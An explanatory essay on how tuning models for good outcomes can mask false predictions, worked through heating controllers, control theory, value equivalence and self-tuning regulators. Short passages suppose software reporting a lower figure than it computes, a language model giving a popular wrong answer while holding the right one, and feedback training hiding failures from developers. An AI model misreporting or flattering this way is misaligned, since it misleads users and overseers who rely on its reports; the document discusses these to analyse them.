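# Can optimising for outcomes hide errors in a predictive model?

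## What does it mean for a good outcome to hide a bad prediction?

Many systems use predictions to choose their actions, and the people who run them usually judge those actions by their results. Good results do not guarantee that the prediction was true. A false estimate can remain in a working system for years because it does not affect the result or because another part of the system compensates for it. Control engineers, operations researchers and AI researchers have each encountered this problem, often under different names. It becomes more serious when someone has adjusted the predictive part of the system until the results looked right.

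A heating controller that has to keep a room at 20 °C makes a simple case. The room loses heat in proportion to the difference between the indoor and outdoor temperatures, so the heat that holds it steady is

$$u = k\,(T_{\text{in}} - T_{\text{out}})$$

where $k$ measures how badly the building leaks. Suppose that $k$ is really 200 watts per degree. When it is 0 °C outside, the room needs 4,000 watts. Suppose also that the controller contains the false value 100 and therefore computes 2,000 watts. On that supply alone the room would settle at 10 °C. It does not, because the controller has a thermometer and keeps adding heat for as long as the reading stays below 20. Engineers call this correction integral action, and FBSwiki's *Introduction*, a summary of the opening chapter of Karl Åström and Richard Murray's textbook on feedback, explains that it brings the steady error to zero. The correction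 adds the missing 2,000 watts, and the occupants have no reason to suspect that the estimate of heat loss is wrong by half.

### Terms

The *process* is the part of the world that the system has to predict, here the flow of heat through the building. The *predictive model* is whatever the system uses to predict what will happen or estimate what is true. In the controller it is the formula with its value of $k$, but in other systems it may be implicit in a large network. The *downstream objective* is the penalty or reward that measures the results of acting on the predictions, such as the average departure from 20 °C, perhaps with the fuel bill added. A *policy* is the rule the system uses to choose its actions, here the rule that turns temperatures into watts.

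There are two ways to arrive at a value for $k$. An engineer could record heater output and temperatures for some weeks and choose the value that best predicts the record. This is *fitting*. Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give its usual form for systems that learn from reward:

$$\max_{\hat M}\; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a,s')\sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\log \hat M(s' \mid s,a)\right]$$

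Here $s$ is the state of the world, $a$ the action, $s'$ the state that followed and $\mathcal{D}$ the recorded data. The best model $\hat M$ is the one that gave the highest probability, on average, to what happened next. The expression does not include reward. The engineer could instead adjust $k$ until the room is comfortable, without comparing a predicted temperature with a real one. This is *tuning*, which means changing the model, or the system around it, to improve the downstream objective. "Objective mismatch", the term in the title, is the gap between training a model for accuracy and training a policy for reward.

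Fitting does not guarantee a true model either. *Decentralized Thermal Control of Buildings* (2021) describes a building-zone model whose temperature predictions closely matched those of a detailed simulation, although its fitted physical values were unrealistic. But fitting does compare predictions directly with the process, a step that tuning can omit.

The thermostat also runs in a *closed loop*, so its actions affect the data it receives next. *Physical AI* (2026) defines an open-loop controller as one that selects its input without measuring the outcome along the way. Real machines often combine the two, as this heating system does when it adds a correction to a computed 2,000 watts. A closed loop makes the model harder to assess. *The Milieu, Science & Logic of Feedback Control* (2025) points out that engineers judge a controller in an operating environment that the controller's presence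 has altered.

*Regret* puts a number on the harm that a bad prediction does. Liu (2026), in *Decision-Focused Learning*, a tutorial for operations researchers, writes the loss on a single decision as

$$\ell(\hat c, c) = c^{\top} w^*(\hat c) - c^{\top} w^*(c)$$

where $c$ stands for the true costs, $\hat c$ for the predicted costs and $w^*$ for the decision that would be best if the costs in brackets were right. The first term is what the chosen decision really costs, the second is the least it could have cost, and regret is the average difference. A forecast that overstates the cost of a road already too slow to take is wrong, and its regret is zero.

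A family of models is *misspecified* when none of its members matches the process; Liu gives the example of fitting a straight line to a curved trend. The heating engineer can correct a wrong value of $k$ with better data, but a formula that omits wind will be wrong on windy days whatever value $k$ takes. *Adaptive Nonlinear Control with Online Identification and Receding-Horizon Optimization* (2026) lists symptoms of misspecification, including prediction errors that stay large after re-estimation and a model that fits one operating regime but fails in another.

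*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a forecaster is well calibrated, it rains on about 70% of the days when she forecasts a 70% chance of rain.

### Masked errors

A *masked error* is a false prediction that leaves performance on the downstream objective unchanged, or nearly so, under the conditions tested. The false value of 100 does no visible harm while the thermometer works, the weather changes slowly and the heater has capacity to spare. If the thermometer fails and the controller falls back on its formula, the room drifts down to 10 °C. If the owner uses the same formula to choose a new boiler, she buys one half the size she needs. Almost any error will show under some conditions and stay hidden under others, so a claim that an error is masked means very little unless it specifies the range of weather, equipment and uses.

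Masked errors come in three kinds, which call for different responses.

Some hidden errors are harmless omissions. A heating model might leave out the furniture, which affects how fast the room warms up but not how much heat keeps it at 20 °C. The model then predicts the warming speed wrongly, but a controller that holds one temperature day and night never uses that prediction. The omission stays harmless until somebody decides to let the room cool at night and uses the model to work out when to start the heating in the morning.

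In a *compensated error*, a second error or another part of the system cancels the effect of the false prediction. The thermometer's correction is one example. An article in ES Magazine, a trade journal for building engineers, describes a less benign one, in which fans ran continuously and overcooled a whole building, and the reheating system ran all night to warm it up again. Nobody noticed the waste because people judged the system by comfort, and the two faults together kept the building comfortable. Such cases are probably not rare, since NIST, the American standards institute, observes that heating and cooling failures often go unnoticed for long periods.

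The remaining kind is a false statement by a system that may hold better information inside. For example, heating software might calculate the heat loss correctly and use that value to run the heater, but show the owner a lower figure because its developers found that lower figures brought fewer complaints. More measurements of the building would not help, since the software already has the right number. Similarly, a language model that gives a popular but wrong answer may hold the right answer internally, or it may lack it, and only examining the inside of the model can show which.

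Hiding an error is also easy to confuse with making it larger. In the original example, the value of $k$ was wrong from the start, and the correction hid the error. A cheaper controller might have no indoor thermometer and set the heat from the outdoor temperature alone. Suppose its value of $k$ is correct at 200, but the old radiator delivers only 80% of the heat the controller sets. At 0 °C outside, the controller sets the heat to 4,000 watts, the radiator delivers 3,200, and the room sits at 16 °C. After complaints, an installer raises $k$ from the correct 200 to 250. The controller then sets the heat to 5,000 watts, the radiator delivers 4,000, and the room reaches 20 °C.

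Tuning has made a correct estimate of heat loss 25% too high. Changes in the weather will not expose the error, because the two errors cancel at every outdoor temperature. A new radiator will expose it, because all 5,000 watts then reach the room and heat it to 25 °C, but the owner may well blame the radiator. Someone who inspects the controller only after the installer's visit can tell that $k$ is wrong, but not whether the tuning caused the error or covered up an old one. To find out, they would have to compare the model with the process both before and after the tuning.

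### Language models

A large language model, which is an AI system that produces text, is trained in several stages, some of which are fitting and some tuning. In pre-training, developers fit the network to an enormous body of text so that it gives a high probability to each next token (a word or piece of a word) given the tokens before it. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) gives the quantity they maximise as the expected value of $\sum_t \log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$, where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable numbers. The resulting model is called a *base model*. Supervised fine-tuning then fits the network to examples of good answers, which it learns to imitate. Human-feedback training (RLHF) changes the aim from matching text to earning a high score. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their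 preferences, and reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model so that its answers score well with the second model (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2026). Developers commonly add a *KL penalty*, a term that keeps the output probabilities near those of the model they started from. In verifiable-reward training (RLVR), an automatic check supplies the reward, for instance by running a program that the model has written. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes its use on tasks that require factual correctness, such as mathematics and code. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to this kind of training, developers of reasoning and agent systems often skip preference tuning and go straight to verifiable rewards.

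The process being predicted changes between the base model and the finished system. A base model predicts text, including text by people who were mistaken, so it makes no error as a predictor when it correctly predicts how a quack will finish his sentence. But a user who asks the finished system about a medicine wants to know about the medicine. A fall in accuracy at predicting text is therefore a separate finding from a fall in accuracy about the world, and researchers who study how human ratings affect a language model have to specify which one they measured.

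It is also unclear what the "internal model" of such a system would be. The term can refer to the probabilities that the network gives to possible continuations, which a researcher with access can read off and check for calibration. It can also refer to the system's answers to direct questions, or to the network's internal representations. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes these representations as patterns that deep-learning models form from their data and use to recognise relationships and produce outputs. The probabilities, answers and representations may differ. The representations are the hardest to interpret, because a researcher has to work out what a pattern stands for, and a pattern that tracks the truth may play no part in producing the answer.

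### Do masked errors matter?

A pragmatist would say that every model leaves something out, and that an omission is an error only if the model's users need what is missing. In *Model Evaluation* (2020), the philosopher Wendy Parker develops a version of this view. She argues that scientists should assess a model by its adequacy for particular purposes, which she distinguishes from how accurately it represents its target. The essay *More accurate models can be worse* illustrates the point with a thought experiment in which a villain steals a hungry tourist's map and replaces it with a thick book that lists where every resident of the city lives. The book contains far more information about the city, but the tourist can't use it to find lunch. One reader of the essay went further and argued that accuracy has no meaning until somebody specifies a set of questions.

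The pragmatist's case is strongest when all the available models are misspecified, because the designer then can't avoid error and can only choose where to have it. Liu imagines a traveller with two routes, one with a fixed cost of 1 and the other with a cost that depends on conditions $x$. If the traveller uses the line that fits the cost data much better, they switch routes at $x = 4$, when the right place is about $x = 1$. A line with a worse overall fit crosses at the right place and gives nearly the best decisions. Ordinary fitting goes wrong here because it treats all errors of the same size alike. *Smart Predict-Then-Control* (2025) describes the same problem in control engineering, where the controller may depend critically on only a few of the model's parameters. *When an Approximate Model Suffices for Optimal Control* (2026) examines the conditions under which a mismatched model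 even yields the best possible control. Pragmatists see an error that affects no decision as useful, since allowing it can make a limited model more accurate where decisions depend on it.

A sceptic replies that success on one measure is almost no evidence about the parts of the model that the measure does not constrain. Suppose the controller in the tuned heating system uses two estimates, the heat loss $\hat k$ and the share $\hat\eta$ of the ordered heat that the radiator delivers, and orders heat in proportion to $\hat k / \hat\eta$. Comfort requires a ratio of 250. The true pair, 200 and 0.8, gives this ratio, but so do 250 and 1, or 125 and 0.5, so the designer cannot identify the true pair from comfort alone. Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) make the general argument in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*. A true model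 would agree with the observations, but concluding from agreement that the model is true affirms the consequent. Since different models can give the same results, agreement confirms any one of them only in part. Their argument applies to fitted models too, but tuning gives the sceptic more reason to worry, because the designer may never have compared the predictions with the process at all.

Tuning may also remove the evidence of its own failures. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, a 2022 essay, John Wentworth imagines a software executive who pays developers to reduce the error messages on his dashboard. The developers stop their programs from raising messages, so the programs fail silently, and over time the customers' experience gets worse while the dashboard improves. Wentworth argues that human-feedback training similarly fixes some problems in the short term and makes the rest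 harder to see, so engineers lose the chance to correct them. A commenter objected that this treats the design process as either working or broken, when training that fixes some problems and hides others could still do good overall, provided that developers do not overuse it. Wentworth answered that companies would train away the visible problems in any case. That may be a reason for safety researchers to work on something else, but it does not settle the empirical question of how much the training fixes and how much it hides.

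The two sides disagree less about the heating controller than it seems. If it will only ever have to hold this room at 20 °C with this radiator, the sceptic has little to object to, and if the owner plans to replace the radiator, the pragmatist should also want a true value of $k$. They disagree about systems whose future uses nobody can list, such as general-purpose language models, which users may ask about anything. The pragmatist can propose a broader objective that covers more conditions and more kinds of question. That helps with every failure its designers can measure, but the sceptic is concerned about failures they can't measure.

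## How can a wrong model produce the right decisions?

The heating controller with two estimates kept the room comfortable whenever their ratio was 250, no matter how wrong the estimates were. A wrong model can also produce the right decisions in processes that change from one step to the next. An example whose model has only two numbers is small enough to work through completely.

### A model with two numbers

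Let $x$ be a quantity that a controller has to bring to zero, and let $u$ be the correction it applies at each step. The process is

$$x' = 1.2x + 0.5u$$

where $x'$ is the next value of $x$. Without correction, $x$ grows by 20% a step. The controller works from a model of the same form, $x' = ax + bu$, and picks the $u$ for which the model predicts zero, namely $u = -(a/b)x$. Putting that into the real process gives

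$$x' = \left(1.2 - 0.5\,\frac{a}{b}\right)x$$

The result depends on $a$ and $b$ only through their ratio, and any model with a ratio of 2.4 does the job perfectly.

A false model sets $a$ to 2.4 and $b$ to 1.0, both double their true values. A closer model sets them to 1.15 and 0.55, which are off by about 4% and 10%. If $x$ is 10 and the controller does nothing, the process moves to 12. The closer model predicts 11.5 and the false model predicts 24. But the false model has the right ratio of $a$ to $b$, so its controller brings $x$ to 0 in one step. The closer model's ratio is about 2.09, so its controller leaves about 15% of $x$ after each step, and $x$ goes from 10 to 1.55 and then to 0.24. The false model also predicts the next value correctly as long as the controller applies $u = -2.4x$.

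Suppose the owner then wants to hold $x$ at 10. The controller picks the $u$ for which its model predicts 10, so $u = (10 - ax)/b$. With the false model, the terms in $x$ cancel, so the next value is 5 and $x$ stays there. With the closer model, the next value is $9.09 + 0.155x$, and $x$ settles at about 10.75.

| Model $(a, b)$ | Predicted next value from $x = 10$, $u = 0$ | Share of $x$ left after one step, target 0 | Where $x$ settles, target 10 |
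|---|---|---|---|
| True (1.2, 0.5) | 12 | 0% | 10 |
| False (2.4, 1.0) | 24 | 0% | 5 |
| Closer (1.15, 0.55) | 11.5 | about 15% | about 10.75 |

The false model predicts twice the real next value, whatever $x$ and $u$ are. Twice zero is zero, so an action chosen to produce zero does produce it, but an action chosen to produce 10 produces 5.

### Errors that leave the choice unchanged

Most systems have to weigh later consequences as well as the next step, and for that they need a *value function*. $V^*(s)$ is the total future reward to be expected from state $s$ if the system acts as well as possible from then on, with later rewards discounted by a factor $\gamma$ a little below 1. The score of an action $a$ is then its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the state it leads to:

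$$Q^*(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[V^*(s') \mid s,a\right]$$

The system takes the action with the highest score. A wrong model distorts the scores, but the system still makes the right decision if the best action scores highest.

The two-number example fits this scheme. Let the reward at each step be $-x^2$. The best possible controller reaches zero in one step, so $V^*(x) = -x^2$, and any other action scores lower than the best one by a shortfall of $\gamma x'^2$. The false model doubles $x'$, which makes every shortfall four times too large, but the best action still has a shortfall of zero. If the target is 10 instead of zero, the true shortfall is $\gamma(x'-10)^2$ and the false model's is $\gamma(2x'-10)^2$, which is zero for the action that really leads to 5 rather than 10.

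Anand, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *All AI Models are Wrong, but Some are Optimal*, give a necessary and sufficient condition for a model to lead to optimal decisions, assuming that the model's predicted values stay finite when the system follows the optimal policy. In every state, each action's shortfall from the best action, as computed with the model, must lie between two functions of the true shortfall, both of which start at zero and keep rising. The model must therefore rank the truly best actions first, with no inferior action tied with them, but it may rank the inferior actions in the wrong order.

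They also give a simpler condition, which is sufficient but not necessary. Write $\rho$ for the process and $\hat\rho$ for the model. The decisions are optimal if, for every state and action,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\rho}\left[V^*(s') \mid s,a\right] - \mathbb{E}_{\hat\rho}\left[V^*(s') \mid s,a\right] = \Delta$$

where $\Delta$ is a constant. The model can be wrong about the next state in any way at all, provided that it misjudges the average value of that state by the same amount after every action. All the scores then move up or down together. The system will misjudge its total future reward by $\gamma\Delta/(1-\gamma)$, which is 99 times $\Delta$ when $\gamma$ is 0.99, and will still choose correctly. The false two-number model meets the full condition but not this simpler one, because its error about the value of the next state is $3x'^2$ and so depends on the action.

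Both conditions concern perfect decisions, and neither measures how much worse the outcome is when decisions fall slightly short. The closer model fails the full condition, although its controller does nearly as well as the best one. Designers usually can't find an optimal model, so they still have to estimate regret.

Many models satisfy the simpler condition because, once $\Delta$ is chosen, it fixes just one number for each state and action, the average value of the next state. A full description of what may happen next can contain thousands of numbers, and any description with the right average meets the condition. A deterministic model can even be optimal for a random process. Suppose a battery's next charge may fall anywhere between 40% and 60%. If value varies continuously with charge, some charge in that range has exactly the average value, and a model that always predicts that charge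 leads to the right decisions. Anand and colleagues prove that such a model exists whenever the value function is continuous and the possible next states form a connected range. They count this in favour of deterministic models, which are easier to plan with.

They would choose the model that best fits the data among those that satisfy the condition. This would answer part of the sceptic's worry, since the designer would give up accuracy only where decisions required it. But the condition contains $V^*$, which nobody knows until they have solved the problem. In practice, they therefore propose fitting a model first and then tuning it with reinforcement learning on the real system. The tuning does not keep the model near the truth unless the designer also keeps a penalty for poor fit.

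### When the average is enough

The most common fitted model predicts the average next state and ignores the variation around it. Least-squares fitting targets this average. In some problems, this model is enough to give optimal decisions, and the constant-gap condition explains why.

The textbook case has linear dynamics, random noise added to the state, and a penalty that grows with the square of the deviation. For a single state variable $s$, the value function is then $-Ss^2$ plus a constant, where $S$ is positive. If the next state has mean $m$ and the noise has variance $\sigma^2$, the average value of the next state is $-Sm^2 - S\sigma^2$, up to the same constant. The mean model predicts $m$ exactly but ignores the noise, so it gives $-Sm^2$, which is too high by $S\sigma^2$. This error is the same for every action, so it changes no decision.

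Anand and colleagues extend this to many tracking tasks, in which a controller has to keep a machine at a set point or on a path. If the dynamics are smooth and the system settles into a narrow region, a mean model is close to optimal within that region. This may be why predictive controllers with rough models have worked so well in robotics and process control. The result can also apply to tasks that aim at profit or low energy use, as long as the best policy brings the system to a steady state and the objective is smooth. The guarantee fails if the system keeps moving over a wide region, or if the reward has kinks or jumps.

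Their main illustration of failure is a battery that trades with the electricity grid. Its stored energy $s$ lies between 0 and 1 and follows

$$s' = s + a + w$$

where $a$ is the energy bought or, if negative, sold, with a limit of 0.25 either way. The random term $w$ is the imbalance between what the owner consumes and produces. It has a standard deviation of 0.05 and never exceeds 0.05 in size. Energy costs 2 per unit to buy and earns 1 per unit when sold, and there is a heavy penalty if the charge leaves the range from 0 to 1. The mean model is $s' = s + a$, which is exactly right on average. Anand and colleagues solved the planning problem once with the real process and once with the mean model, and the two policies differed significantly.

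The value function in this problem is nearly linear. If it were exactly linear, the mean model would be optimal, because the average of a linear function is the function of the average. But the best policy lets the charge range over much of the battery and reach the lower limit, where the noise matters. The mean model leaves out the noise, so under it the owner can safely sell down to exactly zero. A real battery with a planned charge of zero will go below zero about half the time and incur the penalty, so a good policy keeps some charge in reserve.

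In a second version the reward is $-|s - \tfrac{1}{2}| - |a|$, which favours keeping the battery near half full and trading as little as possible. The noise is larger, with a standard deviation of 0.1 and a limit of 0.25. The value function now has a sharp peak at half charge, and the mean model again leads to a significantly different policy. A planner using the mean model, which leaves out noise, will correct even a tiny deviation because one small trade seems to end it for good. With noise, the charge will soon move again, so the penalty for a tiny trade is larger than the later penalties it avoids.

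For this second version, Anand and colleagues also computed deterministic models that satisfy the constant-gap condition. With a gap of 0.15, no suitable prediction existed for some combinations of charge and trade. With 0.10 the model had jumps, and with 0.11 it was continuous and defined everywhere. These results fit the shape of the value function, which gives a battery that is certain to be half full a higher value than one that is half full only on average. The constant gap has to account for that difference, which is apparently about 0.11. Even the continuous model was curved, although the battery's average behaviour is a straight line, so in this problem the optimal model describes the average less accurately than the model that fails.

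Both versions are one-variable simulations, and comparing them shows how the policies differ but not how much that difference affects performance. A larger test comes closer to measuring the effect. It used a simulated house in Trondheim with heat pumps in four rooms, based on a linear model fitted to measurements from the real building. The controller had the same linear model without its random term, and its objective combined the hourly electricity price with comfort. Reinforcement learning then tuned the controller's model over 90 simulated days. In separate ten-day trials, performance improved by about 9% on average.

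That is a sizeable gain for a model that was already right on average. The noise missing from the model may not account for all of it. The controller planned only 12 hours ahead and solved its problem every half hour, applying six actions before checking the system's state again. Tuning the model could also have compensated for those limits, and the overall score does not show how much each effect contributed.

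### Value equivalence

The battery has one objective, but a designer who wants a model to serve several purposes needs to know how much error each extra purpose rules out. In *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020) start from the policies and functions a planner will use, then work out which models remain acceptable.

Their definition uses the *Bellman operator*, the calculation that planners repeat in order to evaluate a policy. For a policy $\pi$ and any function $v$ that assigns a number to each state, it is

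$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[r(s,A) + \gamma\, v(S')\right]$$

where $A$ is the action that the policy selects and $S'$ is the state that follows. The result is the reward expected from one step plus the discounted worth, as measured by $v$, of the place where the step ends. Two models are *value equivalent* for a set of policies and a set of functions if this calculation gives the same answer with either model, for every policy and every function in the sets. A planner that uses only those policies and functions will never notice which of the two models it has.

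Suppose an action leads to state A or state C with equal probability, but a false model predicts state B with certainty. If $v$ assigns 0 to A, 5 to B and 10 to C, the expected value is 5 under both the true model and the false one, so the two are equivalent for $v$. If they must also agree on a second function, which assigns 10 to B and 0 to A and C, they are no longer equivalent, because the true expected value is 0 and the false model gives 10.

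Each new function adds one equation that the model's probabilities have to satisfy. With three possible next states there are three probabilities, and three independent functions determine them completely. Grimm and colleagues generalise this count. For a process with $|\mathcal{S}|$ states and $|\mathcal{A}|$ actions, when the rewards are known, the set of acceptable transition models has a dimension of at most

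$$|\mathcal{S}|\left(|\mathcal{S}||\mathcal{A}| - mk\right)$$

where $m$ is the number of independent policies and $k$ the number of independent functions. The dimension is the number of directions in which a model can still vary. A process with 10 states and 2 actions has 180 free numbers to begin with. If the policies cover both actions, five functions reduce the freedom to 100 dimensions at most, and ten functions reduce it to zero. Only the true model is then left.

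The true model passes every such test, but the designer's family of models may not contain it. If it doesn't, a long enough list of tests rules out every model in the family, and the designer has to shorten the list or tolerate some error. Even when some model in the family passes every test, the one with the highest likelihood may not, because likelihood doesn't take into account which policies and functions matter. Grimm and colleagues argue that several successful programs rely on some form of value equivalence, including MuZero, which learned to play board games and Atari games with a model trained for planning.

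Most planners need far fewer functions than the full list. In *Proper Value Equivalence*, Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021) require only that the model give each policy its correct total future reward. Even when this weaker requirement covers every policy, more than one model can meet it. All of those models lead to optimal plans, but they can be badly wrong about anything that does not affect reward. For example, if the state includes the background of an image, a model can predict any change in that background.

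The guarantee still requires correct values for every deterministic policy, including policies the system will reject, because an omitted policy might be the only optimal one. The false two-number model does not meet this requirement. It predicts growth of 140% a step instead of 20% under a controller that does nothing, so it gets the value of that policy wrong, but it still leads to the best policy for a target of zero. Proper value equivalence is therefore a safe rule for a designer who does not yet know which policy is best, although some models that do not satisfy it also lead to the best policy.

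The correct values also depend on the reward, so a model with the right values for one task may have the wrong ones for another. Each added task can rule out more false models. The broader objective that the pragmatist proposes therefore pushes a model towards the truth, but only in the respects that the added tasks depend on.

### Changing the cost instead of the model

A designer can also compensate for a false model by changing the reward instead of the model. In the two-number example, the process settles at 5 when the controller uses the false model and a target of 10. If the designer enters a target of 20, the controller applies $u = 20 - 2.4x$ and the process settles at 10. The true model with a target of 10 gives the same formula, so nobody could tell from watching the two controllers which one has the false model and the false target.

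Engineers use this freedom in *model predictive control*. *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (Reiter, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) describes a controller that simulates the future with an internal model at every step and solves for the plan with the lowest total cost. That total is the sum of a stage cost for each simulated step and a terminal cost for the state in which the simulation ends. The controller applies the first action of the plan, measures what happened and plans again.

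Gros and Zanon (2019), in *Data-driven Economic NMPC using Reinforcement Learning*, proved that changes to these costs can make the controller optimal even if its model is wrong. With $V^*$ and $Q^*$ now standing for costs to be minimised, the stage cost that does it is

$$\hat L(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat\rho}\left[V^*(s') \mid s,a\right]$$

The subtracted term is the future cost according to the false model. When the controller plans, it adds the same term back, which leaves the correct score $Q^*$. This requires the terminal cost to be the true $V^*$. If the model is accurate, the formula returns the original cost. Otherwise the cost function cancels the model's mistake, which makes this a compensated error in the strict sense.

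The worked example has a single variable. Noise aside, the process is $s' = s + a$, and each step costs $s^2 + 2a^2$. The best rule is $a = -s/2$, with a total cost of $2s^2$. If the controller is given the false model $s' = 2s + a$, the formula produces a stage cost of $-5s^2 - 4sa + 2a^2$. The term $-5s^2$ rewards the controller for being far from zero, the opposite of what the designer wants, yet the controller still keeps the process near zero optimally. An engineer who read only the cost function would be badly misled about what the controller does.

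The cancellation can also fail. Under the correct rule, the false model predicts that $s$ will grow by half at every step. This does no harm if the controller plans over a limited number of steps and has the right terminal cost. If it plans over unlimited steps with no terminal cost, its rule becomes $a = -4s/3$. The real process still settles, but the total cost is about $5.1s^2$ instead of $2s^2$. Gros and Zanon therefore consider it highly desirable for the model to remain stable under the optimal policy, so that the terminal cost has little influence on the decisions.

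Nobody can compute the ideal cost directly, since it depends on the true process. Gros and Zanon say that in most non-trivial cases, no setting of a practical controller's parameters reproduces it exactly. They use reinforcement learning to adjust the parameters the controller has. In one simulation, random disturbances kept pushing a variable below its lower limit, and the tuning could alter both the costs and the model. The controller learned to avoid the heavily penalised violations, but its model did not converge to the real process. The tuning worked mainly by adjusting the gradient of the stage cost and a constant offset in the model. Since the disturbances were always zero or negative, part of that offset may have made the model more accurate. With the model held fixed, tuning mostly tightened the limits and improved performance less.

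A second simulation, of an industrial evaporator, gives some evidence that such tuning responds to errors in the model. The controller had to keep the concentration of the product above a minimum, but its model left out random variation in the inflow and the temperatures. Compared with a controller designed from the model alone, the tuned controller kept the concentration further above the minimum and lowered the cost by about 7%. When Gros and Zanon removed the variation, so that the process matched the model exactly, tuning barely changed the parameters.

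Control engineers still build on this result. *Integrated Online Monitoring and Adaptation of Process Model Predictive Controllers* (2026) applies it to process control, adding cost terms that can restore performance when the prediction model becomes inaccurate. *Cost-Matching Model Predictive Control for Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) uses learning to adjust a walking robot controller's predictive model and costs together. Joint tuning gives the controller more ways to perform well, but it makes the parts harder to interpret separately. An engineer who later uses the tuned model on its own, to simulate a new robot or plan a different task, no longer has the costs that compensated for its errors.

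## Why does a system's own experience often fail to reveal the error?

An engineer who doubts a tuned model will probably begin by comparing its predictions with the operating record, which is long and takes no extra work to collect. A badly wrong model can pass this check, because a system that always acts the same way produces data only about that way of acting, and many false models predict such data as well as the true one does.

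The process $x' = 1.2x + 0.5u$ shows why. Suppose that a small random disturbance also enters at each step, and that the controller always applies $u = -kx$. A model with the numbers $a$ and $b$ then predicts

$$ax + bu = (a - bk)\,x$$

The record determines the combination $a - bk$, which must equal $1.2 - 0.5k$, but not $a$ and $b$ separately. All the pairs $(a, b)$ that satisfy this equation lie on a straight line and predict the record equally well. A longer record does not help, because $u$ is always an exact multiple of $x$.

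With $k = 2.4$ the true combination is zero, so the line is $a = 2.4b$. The false model (2.4, 1.0) lies on this line, and its only prediction errors are the random disturbances, which the true model can't predict either. The closer model (1.15, 0.55) lies off the line. It predicts $-0.17x$ instead of zero, which makes its mean squared error about 3% higher. A statistician who compared these two models on the operating record would choose the one further from the true model, and would grow more confident as the record grew.

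### The cost of varying the actions

Any departure from the fixed rule provides new information. If the controller also runs for a while with $k = 2$, the second record gives $a - 2b = 0.2$, and the two lines cross only at the true values, $a = 1.2$ and $b = 0.5$. Adding a random signal $d$ to the action also exposes the error, because the process responds by $0.5d$ while the false model predicts a response of $d$.

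Campi and Kumar (1998), in *Adaptive Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control*, describe engineers who probe a system by adding such a signal, known as dither, or by occasionally breaking the control loop. They caution that the probing has to be small or rare enough not to raise the quantity the controller is meant to minimise. In the two-number process, let that quantity be the average of $x^2$, and let the disturbance have a variance of 1. Dither with variance $v$ raises the average from 1 to $1 + 0.25v$, and after $T$ steps the standard error of the estimate of $b$ is about $1/\sqrt{vT}$. With $v = 1$, the engineer needs 400 steps to reduce the standard error to 0.05, a tenth of the true value of $b$, and the average is 25% higher during those steps. With $v = 0.04$, the average is only 1% higher, but reaching the same standard error takes 10,000 steps. The total increase in $x^2$ over all the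 steps is 100 on average in both cases, and halving the standard error would quadruple it.

How much this matters depends on where the system runs. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, observes that reinforcement learning researchers have usually had a simulator in which they can vary the actions freely and easily. Econometricians mostly work with choices that people made for their own reasons. Their defining difficulty is identification, the question of whether the data can distinguish the true model from others that would produce the same observations.

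A changing target can replace deliberate probing. Kumar and Praly (1987) proved, for a class of adaptive controllers, that the estimates converge to the true values if the sequence of targets varies enough for the complexity of the system. In the two-number process, a single target of 10 is enough to reveal the error, because the false model predicts 10 and the process delivers 5. This check fails if the model also contains an adjustable constant and the engineer lets the controller adjust only that constant. The constant ends up at $-10$, which has the same effect as entering a target of 20 instead of 10. The process then averages 10, as the model now predicts, even though $a$ and $b$ are both still twice their true values.

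### Self-tuning regulators

Control engineers encountered the problem in the 1970s, when they began to build regulators that learn while they operate. A *self-tuning regulator* re-estimates its model at every step from its own data and then acts as if the latest estimate were true. Åström (1975), in *Self-Tuning Regulators*, works through a case in which the estimate is wrong and the regulator is nevertheless the best possible. The process is

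$$y_{t+1} = -a\,y_t + b\,u_t + e_{t+1} + c\,e_t$$

where $y$ is the output, $u$ the action and $e$ a random disturbance, a fraction $c$ of which carries over to the next step. The regulator has to keep the variance of $y$ as small as possible, and the rule that achieves this is $u_t = \frac{a-c}{b}\,y_t$. The regulator's model omits the carry-over and assumes that $b$ is 1. It is therefore misspecified, with a single number $\hat a$ left to estimate.

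At each step the regulator picks the action for which this model predicts an output of zero, namely $u_t = \hat a\,y_t$, so the prediction error equals the next output. Least-squares estimation settles only where the errors are uncorrelated with the data used to make the predictions, which here means that each output must be uncorrelated with the one before. Åström shows that the only stable setting with this property is $\hat a = (a-c)/b$, the optimal rule.

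If $a = -0.5$, as in Åström's simulation, and we choose $b = 1$ and $c = 0.7$ for illustration, the estimate of $a$ settles at $-1.2$. According to the model, an output left alone grows by 20% each step, when in reality it halves. The estimate in Åström's simulation was also biased, yet after 50 steps the loss was very close to the minimum attainable with known parameters. The error came from ordinary fitting to data shaped by the regulator's own actions, not from tuning the model for good results.

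*On Self-Tuning Regulators* (Åström and Wittenmark, 1973) had already established the general result for linear systems. It proves that if the estimates converge, the resulting rule is the one an engineer would compute with full knowledge of the process. The abstract calls this "somewhat surprising", given the bias in the estimates. Companies also used regulators of this type without first obtaining correct models. By 1975 Åström could list examples on a paper machine and an ore crusher, as well as an autopilot that had steered a supertanker for more than a year.

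The values the estimates converge to depend on the algorithm. Becker, Kumar and Wei (1985), in *Adaptive control with the stochastic approximation algorithm*, studied a simpler method, which adjusts the estimate slightly after each error. They proved that, unless a simpler controller would do equally well, the estimates converge to a random multiple of the true parameters. This multiple differs from one with positive probability, and in some cases with certainty.

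In the two-number process, each correction moves the estimate $(a, b)$ in the direction of the data $(x, u)$, or directly against it. The controller has chosen $u$ so that $ax + bu = 0$, so the correction is always at right angles to the estimate and, by Pythagoras's theorem, can only make it longer. The true pair (1.2, 0.5) has a length of 1.3, so an estimate that starts out longer than that can never reach it. The estimate can still turn until it points in the right direction, where the ratio of $a$ to $b$ is 2.4 and the control is perfect.

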